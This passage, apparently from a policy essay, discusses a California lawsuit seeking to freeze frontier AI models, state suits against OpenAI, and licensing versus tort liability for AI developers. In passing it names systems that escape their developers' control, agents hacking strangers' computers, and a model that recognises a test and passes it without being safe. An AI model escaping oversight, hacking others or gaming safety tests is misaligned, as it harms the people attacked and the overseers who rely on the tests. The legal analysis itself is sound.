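- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
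- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits cite as evidence the Hugging Face break-in, a breach of an Australian government health database, and the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

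To sue under this law, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, a requirement for private claimants since 2004. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work. That could be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

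They must then show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Hacking already breaks other laws, so that part of the complaint is fairly strong, but no statute forbids building a more capable model. California's legislature chose in SB 53 to make developers disclose and report risks, and the companies will probably argue that a judge shouldn't replace that choice with a ban. Amodei's estimate is an embarrassing admission, but it is an opinion about the future of AI in general, not evidence that a particular model will cause a particular harm.

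The order may be the hardest part of the lawsuit to win. A judge who wanted to stop agents from attacking strangers could choose a much narrower remedy, such as telling the companies to isolate their tests better. It is also unclear how a court would decide whether a model was "more capable" if it were better at medicine but worse at hacking. The order would not bind developers outside the case, including Chinese ones. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but considers the case for this injunction much weaker. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted such suits could succeed.

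According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled by 13 November. No ruling appears to have followed. If the case survives an attempt to dismiss it, the nonprofits could demand the companies' internal estimates of catastrophic risk, which might be more useful than the freeze. The companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate suit accuses four of them of illegally agreeing to do so.

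Narrower requests may be more likely to succeed. Florida's motion for outside checks on OpenAI's new models was still pending in November. The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, a condition that may be so hard to meet that the order would nearly amount to a ban. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests the motion may have contributed, but the company was also dealing with the hacking incidents and several investigations.

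### Permission before release

A licensing rule deals with the $10 trillion example more directly, because a regulator could refuse to let the developer release the model until it had done the $200 million of testing. The rule would not depend on the company's wealth or require anyone to be hurt first. American law already requires drug makers to show that new drugs are safe and effective before selling them. Mandatory audits and reports also act before harm occurs, but they don't usually give anyone the power to block a release.

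Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which is why the debate has been hard to settle. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with scholars who would use tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. He prefers liability because it puts the cost of a risk on the company that creates it. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of, whereas a licence holder may stop looking once it has met the conditions of its licence.

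The advantage of liability depends on the company expecting to pay, so it is weakest for the disasters that worry Weil most. Licensing has limits too, because it relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test may pass without being safe. The regulator also has to decide who needs a licence. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but Anthropic (2026) notes in its proposals for regulation that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

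Licensing can also cause harm that nobody compensates. If a six-month delay holds back a model that would have helped doctors catch more cancers, the patients who die as a result will not know about the delay and cannot sue the regulator. Licences therefore make most sense for the few models that could cause a disaster too large for any company to pay for. A health chatbot's dosing errors are dangerous, but the victims can sue and the developer can afford to compensate them.

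Lawmakers could combine licensing with liability. In 2009 the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep the damages she had won from the drug's maker, even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's label. A licensed AI developer could likewise remain liable for harm the regulator failed to foresee.
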